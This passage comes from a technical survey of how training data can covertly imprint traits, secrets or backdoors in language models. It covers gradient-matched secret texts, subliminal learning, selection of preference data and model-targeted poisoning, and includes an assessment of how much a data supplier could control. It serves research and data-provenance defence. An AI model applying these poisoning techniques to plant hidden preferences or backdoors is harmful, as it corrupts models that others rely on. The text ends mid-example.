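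Influence estimates have often ignored all this. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes TracIn, a well-known method that adds up products of gradients over saved copies of a model, as exact for SGD but missing Adam's scaling. To find out how much this matters, Deng and colleagues left one example out of one training step, retrained the model, and measured how the loss changed. They then scored how well the estimated order of the examples' effects matched the true order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, estimates that assumed SGD scored 0.48 and estimates that followed AdamW scored 0.84. For Llama 3.2 1B at its lowest learning rate, the scores were 0.33 and 0.67. Each score rests on only 50 training examples, but the estimates that followed AdamW did better at every learning rate reported. They became less accurate as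 the learning rate rose, and their score for Llama fell to 0.28 at the highest rate.

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) reports a test closer to the problem of rewritten text, in which the task was to find the training example behind a query with the same meaning but different wording. A method that assumed SGD often failed, while a version for Adam kept the true source near the top of its ranking.

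SGD's uneven steps are a more likely reason for its failure to draw the number 67 than these mistaken estimates, which did not arise there. The final model also trained with SGD, so the rewards matched the training. With uneven steps, the generator could lower the average loss by pushing a few of those weights a long way in the right direction, while leaving weights with small gradients on the wrong side of zero. The picture would hardly improve, because it depends only on the weights' signs.

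### A theorem for SGD

Thrush and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the rewards steer the generator in nearly the direction of the gradient of F, the average value of Φ in models trained on the generator's texts. Calculating that gradient directly would bring back the problem of having one reward per dataset, so their method follows the gradient of a substitute, F′, which keeps the texts the generator has already written and adjusts their example weights to imitate a slightly different generator.

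Giving a text more weight is not quite the same as having the generator write it more often. Suppose that an update would make the generator write a certain text twice as often. The real training data would then contain two copies of the text, probably in different batches, whereas F′ has one copy with an example weight of 2. The total gradient is 2g in both cases, but the sum of squared gradients is 2g² for the two separate copies and 4g² for the single weighted copy. F′ therefore matches the average gradient but not the amount of random variation in training.

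For T steps of SGD with batches of B texts, the theorem limits the resulting error:

‖∇F − ∇F′‖ = O(η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT))

The O means "at most some constant times", and the constant does not depend on η, B or T. A larger batch reduces the first term, and a lower learning rate reduces both. The QR settings give about 0.0015 for the first term and 0.022 for the second, though these values only indicate scale because that run used Adam. Without the constant, they can't be read as percentages of error, but they suggest that training length matters more here than batch size.

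The theorem needs strong assumptions. The generator's probabilities must change smoothly as its weights change, and the target property must be bounded and not change too steeply. The target model's loss must be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), but a language model's loss is not convex. The random variation in the gradients must reach every direction. The proof also uses the basic form of reinforcement learning instead of GRPO.

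The theorem's most awkward assumption is that the optimizer is SGD, which failed to produce the pictures in the experiments. That failure does not contradict the theorem, because a reward can push the generator in the right direction without moving it very far. Adam did produce the pictures, but the theorem does not cover Adam and so does not explain why those experiments worked. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for it.

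### Matching the gradient of a secret

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, tried to teach language models secret responses to secret prompts without putting the secrets in the training data. A secret prompt was a string of 256 random tokens, and its response was another 1, 5 or 10 random tokens. Training on the prompt and response together would produce a certain gradient. The researchers looked for other texts with a similar gradient by maximising

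cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_text) = (∇L_secret · ∇L_text) / (‖∇L_secret‖ × ‖∇L_text‖)

L_secret is the loss on the response given the prompt, and L_text is the ordinary loss on the crafted text. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If a secret had the gradient (1, −2), a text with the gradient (−1, −1) would have a cosine of 0.32 with it, and one with (−2, 1) would have a cosine of −0.8.

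In the Dataset Policy Gradient, if the target is to lower the loss on the secret, the reward for a text after one step of SGD is η times the fraction's numerator. Gradient matching divides out the lengths of the gradients and computes them at the weights of one trained model, so it does not follow a training run or account for the optimizer. It also needs a specific text whose gradient it can match, whereas the Dataset Policy Gradient needs only a differentiable measurement.

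Tokens can't be changed gradually, so Bouaziz and colleagues temporarily replaced each token of the crafted text with a mixture of every token in the vocabulary. They adjusted the proportions to improve the match, then drew actual tokens from the mixtures. They made several dozen texts for each secret and scattered repeated copies through the training data.

They then trained new models with 135 million, 360 million or 1.4 billion weights from scratch, on 5 or 10 billion tokens. These models started from different random weights than the model used to craft the texts. Crafted text made up 0.003% of the tokens in the main comparison, and even 0.001% worked for one secret prompt. The models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained without the crafted texts.

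Surprisingly, the secrets carried over to new random weights, where the original gradient no longer refers to the same internal patterns. This is probably because of the output layer, where every model with the same tokenizer has a row for each token, whatever its initial weights. Part of the secret's gradient falls on the rows for the response tokens, and a text can produce a similar gradient on those rows by using the tokens in suitable contexts.

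The crafted text printed in the paper fits this explanation. The printed secret ends with "Hop Walter", and the crafted text also contains that phrase, along with several other uses of "Walter". The data contains some pieces of the secret but not the complete sequence. Planting pieces is not enough to explain the result, though. When Bouaziz and colleagues inserted pairs of prompt and response tokens into random text, the method worked much less well.

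### Proving that a model trained on a dataset

Bouaziz and colleagues meant their method to protect data. An owner can plant crafted texts in a dataset before publishing it, then test whether a suspect model trained on the dataset by asking the model for the secret response. This works even if the trainer prevents the model from repeating its training data word for word, because the complete secret was never in the data.

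The owner gives the model the secret prompt and checks whether the first token of the expected response is among the model's ℓ most likely choices. The owner then adds the correct token to the prompt and checks the next one. Some companies provide the 20 most likely tokens through their public interfaces, so the test does not require access to the model's weights.

Because the owner chose the response tokens at random, a model that never trained on the data can only match them by luck. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each match has a probability of ℓ/V. For L response tokens, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of getting at least k matches by luck is

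p = Σ C(L, j) (ℓ/V)^j (1 − ℓ/V)^(L−j), summed over j = k to L

where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of L. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and ℓ = 20, the chance of a single match is about 1 in 2,457. The calculation makes no assumption about how the model works, so the owner can choose in advance how large a risk of a false accusation to accept. It does depend on the response being random and remaining secret.

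For the model with 1.4 billion weights and four secrets of five response tokens each, Bouaziz and colleagues report p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The formula gives almost exactly this value if 17 of the 20 response tokens were among the model's 19 most likely choices. This result is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the crafted texts. The model might still be unable to write out all four responses unaided, because the owner supplies the correct earlier tokens and counts a token as a match if it is among the model's most likely choices.

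Smaller p-values can also make differences look larger than they are. Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether texts crafted with a model of one size worked on a model of another, using four secrets with one response token each. On a model with 135 million weights, texts crafted with a model of the same size gave p = 8.13 × 10⁻⁴, those from the middle-sized model gave 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and those from the largest gave 3.37 × 10⁻¹¹. By the formula, these values correspond to one, two and three matches out of four. The texts clearly can transfer between sizes, but the evidence that larger models produce better texts for this small model is only one extra match for each step up in size.

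The owner has to know the trainer's tokenizer, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not show that the texts work with a different one. The owner also needs a trained model similar to the trainer's to craft the texts, and has to plant them before the data becomes public. Someone auditing unfamiliar data can't run the test at all without the secret prompt.

### How the crafted texts read

The crafted texts in *Winter Soldier* are not covert. Bouaziz and colleagues did not require them to be readable. The printed example includes the words "famous of Climate article discusses, fulfil to a better the way to", and the rest is no easier to follow. An NVIDIA quality classifier rated all the crafted texts as low quality, and Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could easily filter them out.

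The paper also reports that the texts had an average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model and that a perplexity filter would catch them. But a perplexity of 8.6 would be normal for good prose. The 8.6 is probably the average loss, which would make the perplexity about 5,400.

*Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that matched text can be more readable. Its method is designed to produce small synthetic datasets that can replace real examples in fine-tuning. The method alternates between improving the match with the real data's gradient and turning the result back into words with low perplexity. It turned 5 to 50 real examples of a classification task into 100 synthetic ones, and training on these outperformed training on the real examples by up to 32.4%. Texts crafted with a Phi model also worked for fine-tuning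 Llama 3.2 1B and OPT-1.3B.

However, Nguyen and colleagues imitated gradients that came from ordinary readable text, so unsurprisingly, other readable text could produce similar ones. They did not try to match the gradient of a secret made of random tokens, and readable text may not be able to produce a gradient close to that.

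## How model-written text passes on hidden traits

Both the Dataset Policy Gradient and gradient matching require someone to calculate which texts would produce the chosen change. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text that the teacher wrote but that is unrelated to the trait. This requires no such calculation and can happen by accident. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* later published the work.

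### Owls and numbers

In the best-known experiment, the teacher had a system prompt (a standing instruction for a whole conversation) telling it to love owls. The researchers asked it to continue short lists of numbers and threw away every answer that contained anything other than numbers. The student started as the same model without the system prompt. After training on the remaining answers, it named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

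According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so researchers looking for the cause have mostly used open models, and they have since produced large effects in Qwen too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, and the student named the cat 87% of the time. Without this training, the model does so about 1% of the time, according to Feng's earlier post (2026), *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*.

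Training on numbers might change a model's preferences even if the model that generated them had no hidden trait. To account for this, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also trained control students on numbers from the same model without the trait, and counted only the difference between the two groups of students. As another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers from GPT-4.1 nano across its answers. This kept every number but sharply reduced the transfer, so most of the signal in that model must have depended on the order of the numbers or on which prompt they followed.

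The trait also failed to pass between model families. *Subliminal learning across models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that numbers from a GPT model did not give the teacher's preference to a Qwen model, though preferences sometimes passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The same post mentions that Cloud and colleagues transferred misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, through a model's written reasoning. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, found subliminal learning in seven tasks besides number lists.

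### The theorem and its gaps

Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect in a much simpler setting. A small network, the teacher, learns to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, while a few extra outputs play no part in its training. A student with the same random starting weights then trains only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Although the students never trained on a digit or a label, they recognised 55% of test digits on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

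A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain this. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights slightly. The student then takes one small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. According to the restatement in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), this step moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

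Madl's algebra gives a short proof. Let a₀ be the original outputs, a_T the teacher's, and J the table of how fast each output changes with each weight at the starting point. For a small Δ,

a_T ≈ a₀ + JΔ

If the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the gradient at the start is

Jᵀ(a₀ − a_T) ≈ −JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The student moves against this gradient, so its step is ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether the step agrees with the teacher's change, take the dot product of the two:

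Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is a square times a positive learning rate, so it can't be negative. The loss that language models use puts an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the result still can't be negative.

In the theorem, Δ is a step against the gradient of the teacher's training loss. A student that moves in a similar direction therefore also lowers that loss, even if the outputs it copies have no obvious connection to that loss. This is how a network can learn to recognise digits by copying meaningless outputs.

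Suppose a model has two weights and one output, which rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. Training changes the teacher's weights by (0.2, −0.3), which raises the output by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.02, 0.01). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the two changes is 0.004 − 0.003 = 0.001, so the student still gets closer to the teacher. If the student were a different model, with the same starting output but the effects of the two weights reversed, its weights would change by (0.01, 0.02), the dot product would be −0.004, and it would end up further away. The proof requires a shared starting point so that J is the same for both models.

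If the teacher's weights had changed by (0.1, −0.2) instead, the output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing. Egan and colleagues leave out this case when they say the theorem shows that the student necessarily moves towards the teacher. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that it matters in practice. Using networks that classified both digits and clothes, they taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained the student to copy only the teacher's outputs for digits. In two convolutional networks, the standard type for images, essentially none of the confusion passed to the student. In a narrow network of a simpler type, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as the teacher.

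The theorem also covers only gradient descent, but most of the experiments used Adam. In the first version of the example, Adam's first step would raise both weights by about the same amount. The teacher's second weight fell by more than its first weight rose, so this step would move the student further from the teacher. Transfer under Adam is common, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

One training step also doesn't guarantee anything about the next few hundred. Kitkana and Arora, who used Adam, found that the gradient for copying the extra outputs agreed with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the shared part of the gradient whenever the two agreed, the students' accuracy fell to 10%, even though the students copied the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment was therefore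 enough to cause the effect, at least in this small network. The teacher also has to stay fairly close to its starting point, since Zhang and Chen found that students recovered less of the teacher's ability once it had moved too far.

The owl experiment differs from the theorem's setup in two more ways. First, its teacher was given a system prompt, which changes a model's answers without changing its weights, so Δ is zero and the theorem does not strictly apply. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers. These fit the theorem better. Second, the student sees only the numbers that the teacher happened to write, not the probabilities behind them, so each list is very noisy evidence about the teacher. This is probably part of why demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, a question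 that *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) investigates.

### Which numbers carry the trait

An early explanation by Zur and colleagues was that some tokens are entangled, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of an unrelated number such as "087", and vice versa. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues then removed the entangled tokens from the data and found that the trait still transferred. They traced the transfer to divergent tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would continue a list differently. When they excluded these positions from the student's loss, the transfer mostly disappeared, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

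This is good evidence about where the signal is, but it doesn't explain how an unusual number makes a student like owls. It does help explain why, as Feng's post reports, repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times was less effective than training twice on 25,800 different ones. A single divergent token may be compatible with many traits, and repeating it adds no information. New lists contain new divergent tokens, and only the teacher's actual trait is compatible with all of them.

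Tang and colleagues found that the order of the numbers matters much less in some models. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They took lists from the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40 to 92% of the usual preference in Pythia-160M, a family of small research models, and 5 to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. These results seem to conflict with the shuffling experiment, possibly because the signal takes different forms in different models. That experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a chat model, while Tang and colleagues used models without chat training.

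### What the student learns

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how the numbers lead to the trait. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the system prompt made to the teacher's internal activity, treated it as a steering vector, and compared it with the change that training made to the student's activity. The two changes became more similar in direction as training went on. In students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity between the two stayed at about 0.1.

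Blank and colleagues also intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student, even though the system prompt was still there. When they replaced the system prompt with the vector, the trait did pass. In the trained student, undoing the change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the preference. These tests are stronger evidence than the similarity alone, though the researchers acknowledge that part of the effect remains unexplained.

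Their account predicts which traits can transfer. For 16 animals, they measured how well the vector alone could make an untrained Qwen model favour the animal, and this had a correlation of 0.75 with how well the preference transferred. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not produce a preference, and neither did the training. Random vectors also passed from teacher to student, but without producing a recognisable trait. Because a vector can affect both a model's opinions and its choice of numbers, a student that adjusts its internal activity to imitate the numbers also changes its opinions.

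Hadley and Gultepe partly disagree. Students of a teacher with an added steering vector learned to imitate that vector, but students of a teacher with a system prompt did not, even though their preferences changed at least as much. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues compared the student with the effect of the system prompt itself, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used a vector obtained by asking the model to describe the animal. A student could imitate the prompt's effect without resembling that vector. However, Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on numbers from the prompted teacher, and this failed. They used different models from those in Blank and colleagues' main experiments, so it is still unclear how widely the steering-vector account applies.

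Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines, for example, because people say that cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link were meaningful, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. Copies of a model share these connections, but other models probably have different ones. The result is not proof, because the noise could also have made the models easier to change in general.

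### Hidden traits in text that people wrote

A biased teacher doesn't have to write anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, select existing examples instead. They start from a preference dataset, in which each prompt p comes with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Given a system prompt s that describes the trait, they score each pair by how much s shifts the teacher towards the preferred response:

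w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

Here π is the probability that the teacher gives to a response. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −40 and the other −45 with the system prompt, and −42 and −44 without it. The preferred response leads by 5 with the prompt and by 2 without it, so w is 5 − 2 = 3. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student to favour the preferred responses, without showing it the system prompt.

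Their explanation is that log-probabilities are approximately linear. In simplified form,

log π(r | p, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

where ψ(s) is a vector that depends only on the system prompt and φ(p, r) is one that depends on the prompt and response. Substituting this into the score gives

w ≈ [ψ(s) − ψ(none)] · [φ(p, r⁺) − φ(p, r⁻)]

The first bracket is the change the system prompt makes, and the second is roughly the direction training on the pair pushes the student. A high score means the two point in similar directions. Each pair might have very little effect, but over thousands of pairs the shared component adds up, while the other effects tend to cancel. The student then behaves a little as though it had the system prompt. Lecture notes from MIT describe this process as amplifying tendencies the model already had.

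*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that students trained on selected pairs show more of the trait than students trained on a random subset. Feng and colleagues also made a small OLMo model favour owls by selecting examples from ordinary datasets, including Stack Exchange questions and answers. Every example in such a dataset can be genuine, so proof that a person wrote the text would not rule out an imprint.

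These explanations are mostly compatible. Divergent tokens concern where the signal is in the text, gradient alignment concerns how a training step responds to it, and steering vectors concern what changes inside the student. Log-linearity explains how a large number of weak signals can add up, and it also represents a trait as a direction. Madl argues that different experiments use different carriers, so no single explanation has to cover every case. The exception is that Blank and colleagues disagree with Hadley and Gultepe about what students learn from prompted teachers.

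### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the full weights. They trained each Qwen student on 10,000 lists. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64, with weaker transfer at lower and higher ranks. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. If this held generally, a trainer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

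Feng and colleagues showed that transfer does not generally peak at a middle rank. Nief and colleagues had found that peak using the same learning rate at every rank, but with their settings a lower rank needs a higher learning rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, rank 1 transferred the preference most strongly, and the effect declined steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 lists the preference transferred strongly.

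For each setup, Feng and colleagues report the learning rate that produced the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherent text. A trainer would normally choose a learning rate for other reasons, so the figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually will. They do show that traits can transfer without LoRA, though LoRA makes transfer far easier when data is limited.

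More surprisingly, Feng and colleagues found that methods for keeping a student close to its original weights can strengthen the effect. At rank 256, students barely acquired the preference from 10,000 lists, but with a penalty on large weight changes they acquired it at least about as strongly as students at rank 8. They suggest that a preference is a simple change, and that the penalty makes simple changes more likely than memorising the lists. A dataset's effect may therefore depend heavily on how the student is trained.

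Papers also disagree about whether transfer requires Adam. Blank and colleagues found that ordinary SGD did not transfer the trait, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Nief and colleagues reported that SGD worked about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this. Feng and colleagues found that the number of different lists explains part of the conflict. Over the same 4,500 steps, SGD transferred the preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. AdamW, a variant of Adam, transferred it even from the repeated lists. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia-160M when they used SGD with full fine-tuning. Adam is therefore not necessary, but it is still unclear why Nief and colleagues succeeded with SGD where others failed.

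Different settings probably also explain the conflicting results on Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and tuned their settings for each model, and some of their students chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

The finding that the effect depends on the system prompt has held up better. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt and 20% with one that identified it as ChatGPT. When they trained with the ChatGPT prompt instead, at rank 8, wolves came up in 98% of answers under that prompt and 1% under Qwen's. In the students trained with Qwen's prompt, most of the effect came from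 changes in how the model processed the word "Qwen".

Feng and colleagues used the default system prompt in both training and evaluation, so they did not test whether the trait appears under other system prompts. More data or a better learning rate might make the trait less dependent on the prompt, but their results don't show that. Until someone checks, an auditor who tests a student model under a different system prompt from the one used in training could miss a strong preference.

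### Transfer between model families

Many of the reports of transfer between model families used a different kind of data than Cloud and colleagues did, so they may not directly contradict that work. In *Subliminal learning across models*, Gemma 3 12B answered ordinary questions while expressing a hidden fondness for one of five subjects, including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. The researchers removed answers that matched about a hundred patterns for each subject, then had another model rate the rest three times and discarded any with even a slight sign of the subject. Training on the remaining answers still shifted the preferences of Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B. Models trained on similar answers without a hidden subject did not change in this way.

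Unlike lists of numbers, these answers could still hint at their subject. Answers in the New York data, for instance, repeatedly recommended public transport as a response to climate change. Different models learn such associations from similar text, so it isn't surprising that the preference passed from one to another. Some commenters on the post argued that this should not count as subliminal learning. Either way, an auditor can't rule out a hidden preference in prose just because one model wrote it and a different model was trained on it.

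Log-linear selection also works across models, and it too uses ordinary prose. Passing a trait between models through numbers alone is a harder test. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from OLMo made Qwen's biased numbers harder to predict, which fits the view that the signal in those numbers is specific to one model. However, Feng and colleagues did see weak transfer between base models.

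Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test. Their table compares students of biased teachers with the highest-scoring control student. The last column gives the typical rise in the probability of the teacher's animal, counting only the runs that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
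| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance does not explain these results. When both properties differed, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the effect was usually tiny unless the teacher and student were the same model. The strongest transfers between Pythia models tended to come after long training that made the students worse at ordinary text.

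In the theorem, "the same starting point" means that the two models have the same weights when fine-tuning begins. Starting pretraining from the same random weights isn't enough, because the models can still be quite different by the end of it. The theorem therefore covers only the first row of the table. It gives no guarantee either way for models with different weights, so the transfers in the other rows don't contradict it. Nobody has fully explained those transfers. One possibility is that models trained on similar text, with similar tokenizers, share a few of the links between numbers and animals.

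Traits pass more easily between model families if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text and learn from the probabilities that a teacher with a preference for bears assigned to each next token. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer between two sizes of Pythia almost disappeared when the researchers left animal names out of the loss. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities for animal names had carried the preference.

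A student can learn to favour a name even when that name is removed from the teacher's probabilities. Madl trained students on a teacher's probabilities but left the name of the teacher's favoured company or other entity out of the loss. The student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its previous level, because tokens with similar rows in the output layer carried the preference. Different models develop similar relationships between these rows, so the student and teacher don't need to share a starting point for this to happen.

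### How much a supplier can control

Planting a preference this way requires much less than the method of Thrush and colleagues, who needed GPT-2's weights and had to simulate its training hundreds of times. A supplier can write a system prompt, request unrelated text and filter the answers, without knowing the trainer's optimizer or calculating gradients. If the trainer will fine-tune a commercial model, the supplier may be able to generate the data through that model's public interface. For lists of numbers, the main requirement is to use the same model as the trainer, but prose with faint associations can work even with a different model. Selecting existing preference pairs requires a little more access, because the supplier has to see the probabilities that some model gives to the responses.

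It is harder to control exactly which trait the student acquires. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students often acquired related traits as well as the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues report that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. In *Subliminal learning across models*, some models trained on the Stalin data came to prefer Lenin, and some trained on the Catholic data came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a preference from a mere tendency to mention the subject.

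Experiments on animal preferences may understate what can transfer. Madl found that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false claims, passed to students at about 63% of the teacher's strength, even when the loss excluded the words that marked agreement or correction. The title of a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues reports that learned capabilities and backdoors can transfer too. In each case, the supplier first needs a teacher with the trait. Two other methods don't need such a teacher. Thrush and colleagues could choose the direction in which each of 441 weights should move, and Bouaziz and colleagues could choose a string of random tokens as the secret response.

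## How much can be imprinted and how long it lasts

The QR code that Thrush and colleagues wrote into GPT-2 holds a message of at most 152 bits, and GPT-2 has 124 million weights. A model has room for far more, but someone who supplies training text may not be able to use it, and what they do write may not last.

### What a model can store

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, showed that a model can hold a great deal of chosen data without its owner noticing. In their scenario, a company supplies training code to a customer, never sees the customer's private data, and later reads that data out of the finished model. In their simplest method, the code trains the model normally and then overwrites the last bits of every weight with the customer's compressed documents. This works because a 32-bit weight is more precise than it needs to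 be. In one test, the code stored 70% of the training documents in a classifier of newsgroup posts by overwriting 22 bits of each of its 2.6 million weights, and the classifier's accuracy was still 80.6%, as good as before.

Another of their methods resembles the QR code. It reads a positive weight as 1 and a negative weight as 0, and adds a penalty to the loss for weights with the wrong sign:

(λ/ℓ) Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

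Here θᵢ is a weight, sᵢ is its chosen sign (+1 or −1), ℓ is the number of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that classified faces by gender stored 25 photographs in the signs of its weights this way. The average error in the stored photographs was 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the network was as accurate as an ordinary one.

Both methods require control of the training code, which a supplier of text doesn't have. A third method only adds training examples. Each is an artificial image whose label, male or female, encodes one bit of the secret. The gender classifier learned the labels of 170,000 of these images, which encoded 17 faces from its training set, and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. This took one example per bit, compared with at least 647 texts per bit in the QR run. But the method isn't covert, because Song and colleagues favoured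 images that were black except for a single pixel, and for text classifiers they strung words together without regard to meaning.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a language model can store. They trained small models with GPT-2's design on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and general knowledge doesn't help to predict it. The model's loss on a string, measured in bits, is how much information someone with the model would still need to reconstruct the string. If the loss falls to 104 bits, the model has memorised the other 600. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits for larger and larger sets of strings until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit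 weights raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

At that rate, GPT-2 could store about 450 million bits, three million times the message in the QR code. The exact rate depends on the model and the task. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, with the lower figure taken from an earlier experiment with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight for another family of models that memorised random labels. For a LoRA add-on to a Qwen model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.0 bits per weight. At 2.0 bits, even a rank-8 add-on with 12,288 weights could hold more than a hundred messages the size of the one in the QR code.

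These results don't show how much a supplier could imprint with readable text. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on strings that contained the information openly, whereas a covert supplier can convey it only through the choice of wording. A model can also store a memorised string anywhere in its weights, as long as it can reproduce the string, but a picture needs particular weights. Ordinary text also competes for space. When Morris and colleagues switched to web text, each model memorised less of each passage as the dataset grew. Once the data exceeded the model's capacity, the model began to learn patterns that many passages share. With enough data, it reproduced passages from its training set no more often than passages it had never seen.

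The limit of 3.6 bits per weight applies to what can be recovered from a model's predictions. Song and colleagues stored 22 bits in each weight by writing directly into digits that hardly affect the predictions. Training text can't do this because it changes weights only through the gradient.

The number of interchangeable wordings also limits how much can be imprinted. If each of the 98,304 texts in the QR run had ten places where two wordings would do equally well, those choices could carry at most 983,040 bits, about 6,500 times the size of the message. The message was therefore far below the capacity of both the model and the text. The bottleneck is more likely to be the small effect that each choice of words has on any particular weight.

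### Which weights data can produce

There may also be settings of the weights that a supplier can't reach at all. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much poisoned data it takes to reach given target parameters, meaning a complete set of weights that someone has picked in advance. The supplier adds examples to a clean dataset, and the trainer trains on everything until the loss stops falling. At that point the gradient is zero. For training to end at the target weights w, the poisoned examples must therefore cancel the gradient of the clean ones:

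g_clean(w) + ε × g_poison(w) = 0

Each g is an average over examples, and ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean example. If the clean data push the model strongly away from the target, and each poisoned example can push it back only by a limited amount, the supplier needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Take a classifier with one weight, w, which answers "yes" when w times x is positive. The loss on an example whose right answer is "yes" is ln(1 + e^(−wx)), and its gradient is −x / (1 + e^(wx)). In every clean example x is 1 and the right answer is "yes". The supplier wants w = −1, which would get all of them wrong. There, each clean example has a gradient of −0.731, so training would raise w. To hold it down, the supplier adds examples with negative x, also labelled "yes":

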